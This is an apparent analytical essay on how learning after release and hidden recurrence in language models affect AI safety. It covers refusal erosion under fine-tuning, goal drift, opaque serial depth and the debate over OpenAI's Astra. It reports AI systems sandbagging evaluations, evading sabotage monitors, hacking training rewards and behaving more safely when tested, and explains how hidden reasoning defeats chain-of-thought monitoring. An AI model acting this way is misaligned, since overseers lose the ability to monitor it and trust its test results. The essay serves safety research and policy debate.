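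Six months later, all three results may be out of date, even if nobody has attacked CodeBot. It may have learned much more about exploiting software from security researchers who discussed the subject with it for legitimate reasons. It may refuse less often, since many people who object to a refusal have a legitimate purpose and are happier when it helps. It may also have learned to behave more carefully in conversations that resemble tests, in which case repeating the old tests would make it look safer than it is.

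The Initiative thinks continual learning on this scale is still some way off for leading models. Cursor's Composer is partway there. Cursor can test each version before releasing it, but a new version can come as often as every five hours, so the tests have to be short.

Even a model with fixed weights can behave differently as its notes build up. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) therefore recommends testing models over whole histories of use, with the same memory settings that customers have.

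### Three ways an agent's goals could change

A developer can look through the training tasks before release and remove those that reward bad behaviour, but an agent that keeps learning after release trains on whatever its job provides, so the developer loses control over how it generalises. Subramani and co-authors compare this to how jobs change people. Someone who bills by the hour may become less honest about how long things take, and someone whose pay depends on engagement may drift towards whatever gets attention.

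An agent might also change its goals by thinking about them. An agent trained to be helpful, harmless and honest will meet cases where these goals conflict, and it may decide that one always comes first. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, uses the term "value systematization" for a broader version of this, in which an agent comes to see its old values as special cases of a simpler one. People do this when they move from common-sense morality to utilitarianism. A learning agent could keep such a conclusion after the session ends.

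The essay acknowledges that other researchers doubt this, because an agent can think hard about how to reach a goal without asking whether it is worth reaching. Reflection can also be useful, and Anthropic's published principles for Claude express the hope that Claude will examine its values and come to endorse them. But nobody can predict what values this reflection will produce.

Goals could also spread between copies of a model that share a memory or receive the same weight updates. Alex Mallen, whose argument the essay draws on, thinks dangerous goals have an advantage in spreading this way, because a copy with the goal of long-term influence has a reason to pass that goal on, while a copy whose only goal is to finish its current task does not. The known cases so far are indirect, such as chatbot personas that persuade users to post text that brings out the same persona in other chats.

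The evidence for these three routes is uneven. Many experiments show that training can change a model's behaviour in ways its developer did not intend. The arguments about reflection and spread are plausible but rest mostly on reasoning and analogy, and no one has yet observed either route in an agent that learns over months.

### Harmless fine-tuning and lost refusals

Fine-tuning experiments suggest what learning after release might do to safety training. In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model on ordinary, harmless data can make it more willing to answer harmful requests. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), Guo, Chen and colleagues repeated the test on newer models. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmless general instructions and then measured how many harmful requests it answered.

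| Training | Harmful requests answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| 100 examples, all weights | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| 5,000 examples, all weights | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| 100 examples, low-rank adapter | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| 5,000 examples, low-rank adapter | 44.8% | 65.3% |

The last row is more worrying than the second, even though the second is the most striking. A developer who checked only general knowledge would see a loss of three points and might not notice that the model now answered nearly half of the harmful requests. The second row overstates the danger because training on 100 examples was harsh enough to remove almost a third of the model's MMLU score above guessing, and few developers would release such a model.

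Much of the safety training seems to survive inside the model. Guo and colleagues found that signals favouring refusal still build up through the layers, but that after fine-tuning, signals favouring an answer overtake them. Copying the original model's final-layer activity into the fine-tuned model at the start of its answer restored 97 per cent of the original preference for refusing. Training on ten examples of safe behaviour brought harmful answers back to zero after the 100-example run, and 50 were enough after the 5,000-example run. This looks like the lost access described earlier, where a model retains an ability but no longer uses it. It takes few examples to repair, provided that someone notices the problem.

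Guo and colleagues also trained the model on the 100 examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. It still answered 53 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 76 per cent after training on random examples. Conflict between gradients therefore explains only part of the loss of safety, and screening the data for it would not be enough.

A system that learns during use will train on many kinds of work in turn. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained two models on code, German summaries and science questions, in all six possible orders. Every order made both models less safe. Llama-3-8B answered 5.8 per cent of harmful requests at the start and between 20 and 52 per cent at the end. After training on science questions, the figure was only 10 per cent when they came first but averaged 48 per cent when they came last. A developer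 therefore can't predict the combined effect by testing each kind of training separately and adding up the results.

*RefusalGuard* (2026) likewise found that training on school maths problems weakened safety in two models, though less than training on harmful data did. All these experiments used models with about 2 to 9 billion weights. Larger models tend to forget less, so they may also lose less of their safety training, but these studies didn't test that.

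### When new facts change behaviour

Training can do more than make a model refuse less often. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model on harmful examples in one narrow area could make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. According to *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), this can happen even when the harmful examples are a small share of the training data.

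Few developers deliberately train on harmful examples, but a system that keeps up with the world will often train on facts that contradict what it has learned. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, found that such contradictions can be enough to make a model misaligned. They trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers in maths, trivia, cooking and sport, sorted into five levels from slightly wrong to absurd, and asked it unrelated questions that tend to reveal bad intentions. When the wrong answers were in maths, the share of misaligned responses rose from 4 per cent at the mildest level to over 60 per cent at the most absurd, and the model lost little of its general ability.

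In a more realistic test, the researchers changed one fact at a time, using 12 recent events about which the model clearly knew the truth. Each model learned to state the false version. Those that still represented the true version internally, according to a probe that reads the model's activity, gave the most misaligned answers. The correlation between this internal representation and misalignment was 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another. When the training data described a coherent world in which the false version was true, the model believed it more and behaved better for 11 of the 12 facts.

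Villegas-Suarez and colleagues think the cause is inconsistency between what the model says and what it believes. That fits their results, although a simpler description may be that they had trained the model to lie. Either way, training on real news may be less dangerous than these experiments suggest. All 12 changed facts were false, and the study did not include events after the model's training ended. A model has no strong belief about who won an election that was not in its training data, so learning the winner may not contradict anything in its weights.

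But even training on true facts can have side effects. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes models that were trained on accurate accounts of risky animal behaviour, such as jumping from high cliffs, and then carried that behaviour over to questions about physical safety. Including a few good examples in the context substantially reduced the problem. *VISA* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on factual material sharply shifted a model's measured values.

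### Would open-ended learning wash out a model's values?

Steven Byrnes argues that open-ended progress would require weight updates, and he expects such progress to change a model's values much more deeply. He has in mind something like human history since 30,000 BC, in which people invented new fields and built further fields on them with no outside teacher. He doubts that language models can do this at all, but argues that if they can, material they produced themselves will eventually make up nearly all of their training.

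Learning after release would need some test of success to stay on track, such as whether a proof is valid or a plan works. Byrnes thinks this test would become the model's real objective, and that ruthless pursuit of it would replace the decent behaviour the model picked up from human writing in pretraining, as pretraining became an ever smaller share of its training. If later training grew to nine times the amount of pretraining, for example, pretraining would be a tenth of the total.

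One researcher who replied to Byrnes agreed that weight updates are probably necessary but questioned the rest of the argument. The researcher said a developer could keep adding training in good character so that its share of the training never approached zero. People also learn a lot without becoming ruthless, partly because they interpret new experiences through the values they already have. Much learning comes from noticing something surprising, which is neither copying other people nor pursuing a goal.

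The fine-tuning results suggest that recent training can affect a model far more than its share of the data would indicate. A hundred examples undid most of a model's refusals after trillions of tokens of earlier training, and ten more restored them. This makes Byrnes's worry more urgent, since values could change long before new data had diluted them. It also makes the proposed remedy more promising, because small, regular amounts of character training might have a large effect. But refusing a request is a simple habit, and it is much less clear that ten examples could restore a goal.

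His argument is strongest for a system that works for years on problems where only results count. It applies much less to an assistant that learns one company's habits, because the assistant needs only limited new training and has people nearby to correct it.

### What better retention would preserve

If forgetting erodes safety training, methods that prevent forgetting should protect it. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) tested this on LLaMA2-7B in *Unforgotten Safety*. They gave the model 10,000 examples of safe behaviour and then trained it on maths problems. After plain fine-tuning, it answered 66 per cent of harmful requests. Elastic weight consolidation lowered this only to 45 per cent, Learning without Forgetting to 2.7 per cent and a faster version of gradient episodic memory to 0.9 per cent. The most reliable method across their tests replays old prompts and trains the model to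 match its earlier outputs on them. It lowered the rate to 0.5 per cent, with a maths score of 22 per cent, compared with 25 per cent after plain fine-tuning.

A method that preserves a model's old behaviour also preserves any bad behaviour. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado show this by comparing two kinds of replay, each with 500 stored prompts for every 5,000 new examples. One trains the model on safe answers from the developer, and the other trains it to match its own original outputs. The table gives averages over three task orders. The harmless requests in it look dangerous, and models often refuse them by mistake.

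| Training | Mistral-7B: harmful answered | Mistral-7B: harmless refused | Llama-3-8B: harmful answered | Llama-3-8B: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Three tasks, no replay | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Replay of safe answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Replay of original outputs | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |

Matching the original outputs kept each model close to its starting behavior. This preserved Llama's refusals of harmful requests, but also its habit of refusing harmless ones and Mistral's willingness to answer harmful ones. The same kind of replay did so well in Alssum and colleagues' test because their model had just had thorough safety training. Replaying safe answers improved on the original models, but it made Mistral refuse two-thirds of the harmless requests.

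A developer who discovers that a model knows something dangerous may want the model to forget it, but strong protection against forgetting makes that harder. The developer can drop a stored example from replay or switch off a penalty before retraining, but there might be no such option if the model's design made its memories hard to overwrite. A design that kept each topic in its own memory slots could make removal easier. *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (2026) sensibly warns that retention can also preserve undesirable behaviour, so developers should test safety separately.

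Learning after release also makes leaving dangerous material out of pretraining less effective, because a model that came across the material later could learn it permanently.

Chan argues that solving continual learning "in the right ways" would avoid many of these problems. She borrows the philosopher W. V. Quine's image of beliefs as a web whose edges change easily with experience while the centre stays nearly fixed. A model built this way could learn new facts at the edges and keep its values at the centre. Today's methods can't reliably separate the two, and someone would still have to decide which values belong at the centre.

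### Learning in notes or in weights

The risk depends heavily on where a system stores what it learns. If a chatbot finds a harmful document in its notes, someone can delete the document. If the same material has changed the weights, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares removing it to brain surgery and says nobody knows how to do it reliably. Subramani and co-authors consider all the risks they describe much more severe when updates are unreadable and can move the model any distance from the version its developer tested.

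Readable notes can still make an agent less safe. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes a coding agent that saved its experiences as it worked. None of its model's 480 billion weights changed, but its refusal rate fell by 45 per cent, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. Notes are also easy to copy, so a bad lesson can reach other agents quickly.

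When an agent stores what it learns in notes rather than in its weights, people can more easily find out which lesson caused a problem. *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) does this by freezing an agent's notes partway through a series of tasks, removing one note, and comparing how the agent does on later tasks with and without it. This method could miss two notes that do harm only in combination, but no equally simple test exists for a single lesson stored in the weights.

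For most office work, notes may be enough. If Byrnes is right that the hardest research requires changing the weights, companies will be under pressure to accept the greater risk of doing so where the rewards are highest. Trained memories such as Cartridges fall between notes and weight changes. No one can read them like text, but a developer can remove one without changing the rest of the model.

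### Safeguards for systems that learn

The obvious response to evaluations that expire is to repeat them. Each new test has to compare the system with the version the developer originally approved, because safety, like any other skill, can decline by amounts too small for one test to detect. If the share of harmful requests that a model answers rises by 0.1 percentage points a day, no single day's change would look unusual, but after six months the share would be about 18 points higher. The Initiative proposes limiting how far a model may drift from its approved state and fully re-evaluating it when it reaches the limit.

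Chan points out that a model may adapt to tests it sees repeatedly. Switching off learning during a test and discarding the record afterwards would prevent the most direct form of this adaptation. She also suggests checking whether the model follows rules that should hold in any situation. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws by day and by night, even if the laws have changed since its release.

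Inspecting a few internal features would take less work than running thousands of test questions, and the Initiative hopes it could give early warning, but the evidence so far is discouraging. Earlier research had linked refusals to a direction in a model's internal activity. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments, the version of Mistral that kept this direction almost intact answered 47 per cent of harmful requests, while a version in which it had moved much further answered 1 per cent. A limit on drift should therefore apply to behaviour, at least until researchers understand the internals better.

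An update gate checks each change before it takes effect. For notes, the check can be automatic. *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (Leshin, Shah and Timmis, 2026) describes a tool that scores edits to an agent's skill files by whether they make the agent more likely to seek sensitive data. The tool got the direction right for 62 of 68 edits, which is accurate enough to help decide what a person should read but not to use alone.

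When learning changes a model's weights, checking the training data is not enough. In Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' study, a standard safety filter flagged at most 2.2 per cent of the examples in any false-fact data set, although training on some of those data sets led to broad misbehaviour. The gate would have to train a separate copy of the model, test that copy and release it only if it passed. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues recommend testing whether the model believes a new fact as well as whether it can state it.

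Rollback means returning to an earlier version of the model when something goes wrong. This is easy with low-rank adapters, since the developer can remove the adapter. But the model also loses everything useful it has learned since that version, and a rollback can't undo what the model has already done or remove what it has taught other systems. A detailed log of updates would help developers choose how far back to go. A quick repair might often be better than a rollback, and a system that learns fast could also learn corrections fast.

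These safeguards work best if updates come in batches, with time to test each one. Subramani and co-authors think companies may keep the systems that learn most freely for internal use and release frozen, tested snapshots to the public. Customers would then get a model that hadn't changed since its safety training and testing, while the company's own researchers would work with one that had kept learning since its last evaluation.

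## What more hidden recurrence would change in AI risk

Learning after release would make a model's future behaviour harder to predict. More hidden recurrence would let a model do more of its reasoning without producing any text, which would make it harder to find out how the model reaches its decisions.

### Why models write out their reasoning

A transformer's last layer can send a result back to the first only through a written token. If a problem takes 1,000 layers of consecutive processing, a 100-layer model has to go through its layers ten times and write down intermediate results.

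*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) bases a safety argument on this limit. A second AI system can read a model's chain of thought and flag signs of intent to misbehave. The most severe harms, such as sabotage that avoids detection, probably require long planning, and a transformer has to do part of that planning in text. People can usually understand the text because the model learned language from human writing. Some models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their training.

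On easier tasks, models often write out reasoning that they could have done silently. A monitor can use this text too, but training could eliminate it. Training can't remove the need to write out reasoning on tasks that exceed the model's depth, but hidden recurrence can, because it lets intermediate results return to earlier layers without becoming text.

The paper has about 40 authors, including several who later disagreed about GPT-6 Astra. It warns that models like Huginn might not need to put any of their thoughts into words. Without calling for a ban, it asks developers to consider whether to go ahead with such designs and, if they release the model, to explain the decision in its system card, the safety document published with it.

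### How deep the hidden part goes

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) defined a measure of this limit in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They break a network's computation into simple operations with at most two inputs each. Multiplying four inputs by their weights counts as one step because the multiplications can happen at once. Adding the four products takes two more steps, one to add them in pairs and one to add the two sums. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of such steps between two points that people can read, using the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same thing. Nobody knows how to find that circuit for a large network, so published figures are upper bounds. For Google's Gemma 3 models, they range from 4,490 steps for the model with 1 billion weights to 11,662 for the one with 27 billion.

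Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a rough formula for an ordinary transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is the length of each vector, S is the number of tokens in the text, and both logarithms are rounded up. For a model with GPT-3's 96 layers and vectors of 12,288 numbers, reading 4,096 tokens, this gives 96 × (56 + 12 + 17) = 8,160. Sheffield and colleagues, who did the work at the safety research group Redwood Research, define the simple operations differently from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

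The table applies the formula to variations on the same model.

| Design | Approximate opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 8,160 |
| All layers run twice | 16,320 |
| All layers run four times | 32,640 |
| Final vector passed on at every token, for 1,000 tokens | 8.2 million |

A longer chain of thought hardly changes the first three figures, because every written token restarts the count. According to Sheffield and colleagues, no open-weight model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and they would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. A transformer with a few loops therefore stays in or near the current range, while a network that carries a hidden state through a whole task can be hundreds of times deeper.

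The amount of serial computation also depends on which layer receives the state. If each layer passes its state only to the same layer at the next token, as in a stack of LSTMs, information can move to later layers and later tokens but never back to earlier layers. With 96 layers and 1,000 tokens, the longest path has about 1,100 layer steps, compared with 96,000 if the final vector returns to the first layer at every token. Linear recurrences add much less than either because they can be computed with a parallel scan. Sheffield and colleagues describe the increase for designs like Kimi K3 as moderate but still somewhat concerning.

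Small engineering decisions can have large effects on a model's depth. Huginn can save memory by letting later loops overwrite the keys and values stored by earlier ones. The first loop at each token can then read results from the last loop at the previous token, so hidden computation can build up across the whole text. Sheffield and colleagues say the depth of such a model grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

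Hidden memory has a similar effect. If a model saves vectors at the end of one session and builds on them in the next, its opaque serial depth has no fixed limit. A continual-learning method that stored lessons this way could let even a shallow model reason at length without writing its reasoning out. Sheffield and colleagues also count layers that update their weights as the model reads, though they say this is debatable. They don't count ordinary retraining between sessions.

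All these figures depend on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts many tokens at once and revises them in repeated passes. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its depth at 28.6 times that of the matching Gemma model if people can't interpret what passes between revisions, and 1.1 times if they can. Sheffield and colleagues would use the higher figure because the model passes hidden vectors along with the draft. Under their rules, tokens count as readable if the model first learned them from material people can understand and developers have not since added new symbols or given the old ones a different use. A chain of thought that turns into gibberish during ordinary training still counts as readable, so the measure shows how much hidden reasoning a model could do but not how clearly it writes.

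### Neuralese and AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario of how advanced AI might develop, helped make "neuralese" a common term for hidden reasoning. Astral Codex Ten, a blog by one of the scenario's authors, says neuralese is a prelude in the scenario to AI systems that escape human monitoring. Some critics of the scenario had accused its writers of misleading readers by including a hypothetical technology.

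The blog describes a model that sends its finished thought back to the first layer instead of writing it down, and repeats this for as long as a problem requires. Such a model is much closer to the last row of the table than to a transformer with two or three loops.

A model can hide a plan without looping. If a harmful plan took 1,000 layers to work out, an ordinary 1,000-layer transformer could hide it just as well as a 100-layer model run ten times. The blog post uses this comparison to explain why OpenAI defended Astra by talking about its depth.

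### The dispute over Astra

After reports that Astra was a looped transformer, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood, wrote that it might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" if true. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes both this and the reply from OpenAI's Pachocki that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

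Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was right, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) also reports that several experts worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read how their models reasoned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project and worked on AI 2027, told Pachocki that he was concerned even if OpenAI itself went no further. Buck Shlegeris, head of Redwood, warned that scaling up the technique could end monitoring altogether, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI навчила Astra думати інакше*, which relays The Information's reporting.

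"Redline" is a strong word for what the industry had agreed to. The 2025 paper, which Pachocki, Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Shlegeris all signed, recommends that developers weigh and document such a decision but does not recommend ruling it out. Adler may have meant an informal norm, which a public fight over the first apparent breach could strengthen.

Greenblatt also worried that OpenAI might have trained Astra to use many loops but limited the number for now. Competition could then push the company to raise the limit. An ordinary transformer's depth is fixed before training, but a looped model could do most of its training with few loops and learn to use more at the end.

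If Pachocki's figure is correct, Astra still has to write down its reasoning on hard problems, contrary to the claim that it can already reason at length in secret. But GPT-4 may not be the most useful comparison. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4. If GPT-4 had 120 layers, for example, and Astra's immediate predecessor had 80, an effective depth of 240 would be twice GPT-4's depth but three times the predecessor's. Outsiders can't check these numbers.

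The effect of a doubling is also unclear. One estimate from open models is that having 1.3 times as many layers doubles the length of the tasks a model can do without written reasoning, so twice as many layers would make the tasks about six times as long. But the researchers have little confidence in the exact number, and repeating layers probably helps less than adding new ones. A rough calculation based on the same research suggests that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its success at evading monitors in one test, which makes a doubling look much less serious by that measure.

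The figure can't be used to predict the loop counts of future models. RBC-Ukraine reports that people at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also discussed similar methods. However, a rapid race to hundreds of loops seems unlikely, because the largest looped models with published designs use only two.

Passing vectors from token to token may be the more dangerous precedent, because it adds far more depth than looping and outperformed it in Huang and colleagues' experiments. A norm that restricted looping but allowed vector passing would leave the larger risk unaddressed.

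### What OpenAI found in its own tests

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The system card calls the overall decrease in monitorability "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

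OpenAI points out that most of these results come from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking text, and it thinks the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need less reasoning. It also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. This is good news if the flags reflect what the model did, but if they depend partly on its chain of thought, some of the improvement could come from Astra no longer writing down incriminating thoughts.

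Astra differs from Sol in many ways besides the loops, so the loops may not explain the drop in monitorability. OpenAI says it changed the pretraining data and the grading in reinforcement learning, and Astra is also a more capable model. Korbak and colleagues had listed several ways that training alone could make written reasoning less informative. More reinforcement learning on final answers can pull the text away from ordinary language, and rewards for short or tidy reasoning can make the text a less accurate record of how the model reached its answer.

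Kahn quotes Pachocki as expecting monitoring to get harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". Sheffield and colleagues, writing in November 2026, still call the cause unclear but think the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant part of it. OpenAI describes the risk as concentrated in tasks that need less reasoning. Extra depth would produce that pattern, but we would also expect it from any model that has become better at solving short problems silently.

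OpenAI could separate these causes by training two smaller models on the same data with the same rewards, one looped and one not, and comparing their monitorability at equal performance. A third model with as many separate layers as the looped model's effective depth would show whether any difference came from looping or from depth. Running Astra with fewer loops would be easier but less informative, because Astra might perform badly at a setting it wasn't trained for.

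### Reading the loops directly

Because Huginn's training used a random number of loops, its output layers had to work with states from many different depths. A developer could therefore decode the state after each loop and give the results to a monitor. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) describes two ways to decode the state. The logit lens converts it directly into token probabilities, while the coda lens first runs it through Huginn's last two layers.

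A February 2026 study found that Huginn's intermediate states could be decoded. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) measured how often the logit lens predicts the token the model then writes.

| Model and point in the computation | Matches with the written token |
|---|---|
| Huginn, throughout the loops | 15–25% |
| Huginn, after its last layers | 63% |
| Ouro, in the middle of a loop | 1–7% |
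| Ouro, at points where training scored its predictions | 64–71% |
| Qwen, middle layers | at most 9% |

Huginn's hidden states are easier to decode than those in the middle layers of the Qwen model, which has no loops. A looped model might be easier to inspect than an ordinary transformer of the same depth, at least if its developer trains it to give an answer after any number of loops.

These results come from only eight prompts. A match is also of little use to a monitor, because the model is about to write that token anyway. Tokens that do not match could be more interesting, but it is hard to know whether an unexpected one is an intermediate thought or noise. In an informal test of Ouro, the decoded token was the same after every loop in more than 95 per cent of cases. A monitor could concentrate on the few that changed, but many of those changes only affected the wording.

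Decoding also yields one token per state, whereas a chain of thought can explain a plan over many sentences. More importantly, a model doesn't have to pass its reasoning through the decoded token, because the rest of the vector goes on to the next loop even if no one can read it. Decoding might give a monitor useful extra evidence, but it can't replace a chain of thought that the model needs to solve the problem.

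### Is an incomplete record worth keeping?

Written reasoning already leaves out much of what happens inside a model. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a chain of thought can look harmless while the incriminating reasoning stays in the hidden layers, and that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning. Some critics argue that the field would be better off without chain-of-thought monitoring because it gives developers false confidence.

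A clean chain of thought is weak evidence of safety, but a monitor can be very useful without a complete record. Suppose it has a 5 per cent chance of noticing a problem in each written step of a harmful plan, and the chances are independent. It will catch a plan with 50 written steps 92 per cent of the time. If a deeper model writes only five steps and does the rest internally, that falls to 23 per cent. The monitor becomes less useful as the model writes down less of its reasoning.

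After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could piece together what had happened, though the chains of thought had not prevented the attack. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* points out that developers also have commercial reasons to keep chains of thought readable, because they use them to find bugs and detect misuse. The essay doubts that those reasons, or safety, would be enough if hidden reasoning made models much more capable.

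### Disclosure, limits and law

Sheffield and colleagues want developers to report the opaque serial depth of their models, and suggest that companies that keep their designs secret report it as a multiple of a public model's depth, with both calculated the same way. Developers can calculate depth from the planned design before training, which they cannot do for monitorability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have published a program that estimates depth in seconds, though its figures are about 28 per cent higher than careful hand calculations.

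Pachocki's statement about GPT-4 was an informal disclosure of this kind. A better one would give the greatest depth the model reaches in use, with a public model for comparison. For a looped model, it should also give the number of loops used in training, which would address Greenblatt's second worry. An outside auditor could check the figures without publishing the design. Such a disclosure would be a small burden on developers, and it would have answered most of the factual questions about Astra within a day.

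Depth figures should come with tests of monitorability, because a shallow model can still write misleading or unreadable reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues think the measure overstates the depth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, where a long chain of very small calculations raises the count. The measure can also miss a change for the worse, for example if agents that already reason in hidden states start to exchange those states instead of text.

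Companies could also agree on a maximum depth. Current models are so much shallower than models that carry a hidden state through a task that the exact limit hardly matters. A limit of 50,000, for example, is about three times the depth of the deepest open models that reason in text, but it would still rule out passing the final vector on for more than a few tokens in the 96-layer example. The limit should apply in training as well as in use, or a company could train a very deep model and wait for a reason to use it. Companies could reach such an agreement most easily now, while hidden reasoning has little known advantage at large scale.

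Companies may not keep to a voluntary limit once one of them expects to gain from breaking it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has therefore called for legislation to stop a race between the laboratories, according to RBC-Ukraine. A law could bind companies that refuse to sign an agreement, but it would need a definition that holds up in court. Such a definition is difficult to write because a model's depth can depend heavily on what counts as readable. For DiffusionGemma, it varies by a factor of 26. A fixed rule could also block useful work. Korbak and colleagues think training a model's reasoning directly might sometimes improve its behaviour more than it harms monitoring, and they warn against unconditional promises to keep chains of thought as they are.

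Lawmakers could start by requiring developers of the largest models to report depth and monitorability to a regulator, and to notify it before they train a model far deeper than existing ones. The regulator could then ask for tests before the company spends hundreds of millions of dollars on the model and becomes reluctant to abandon it.
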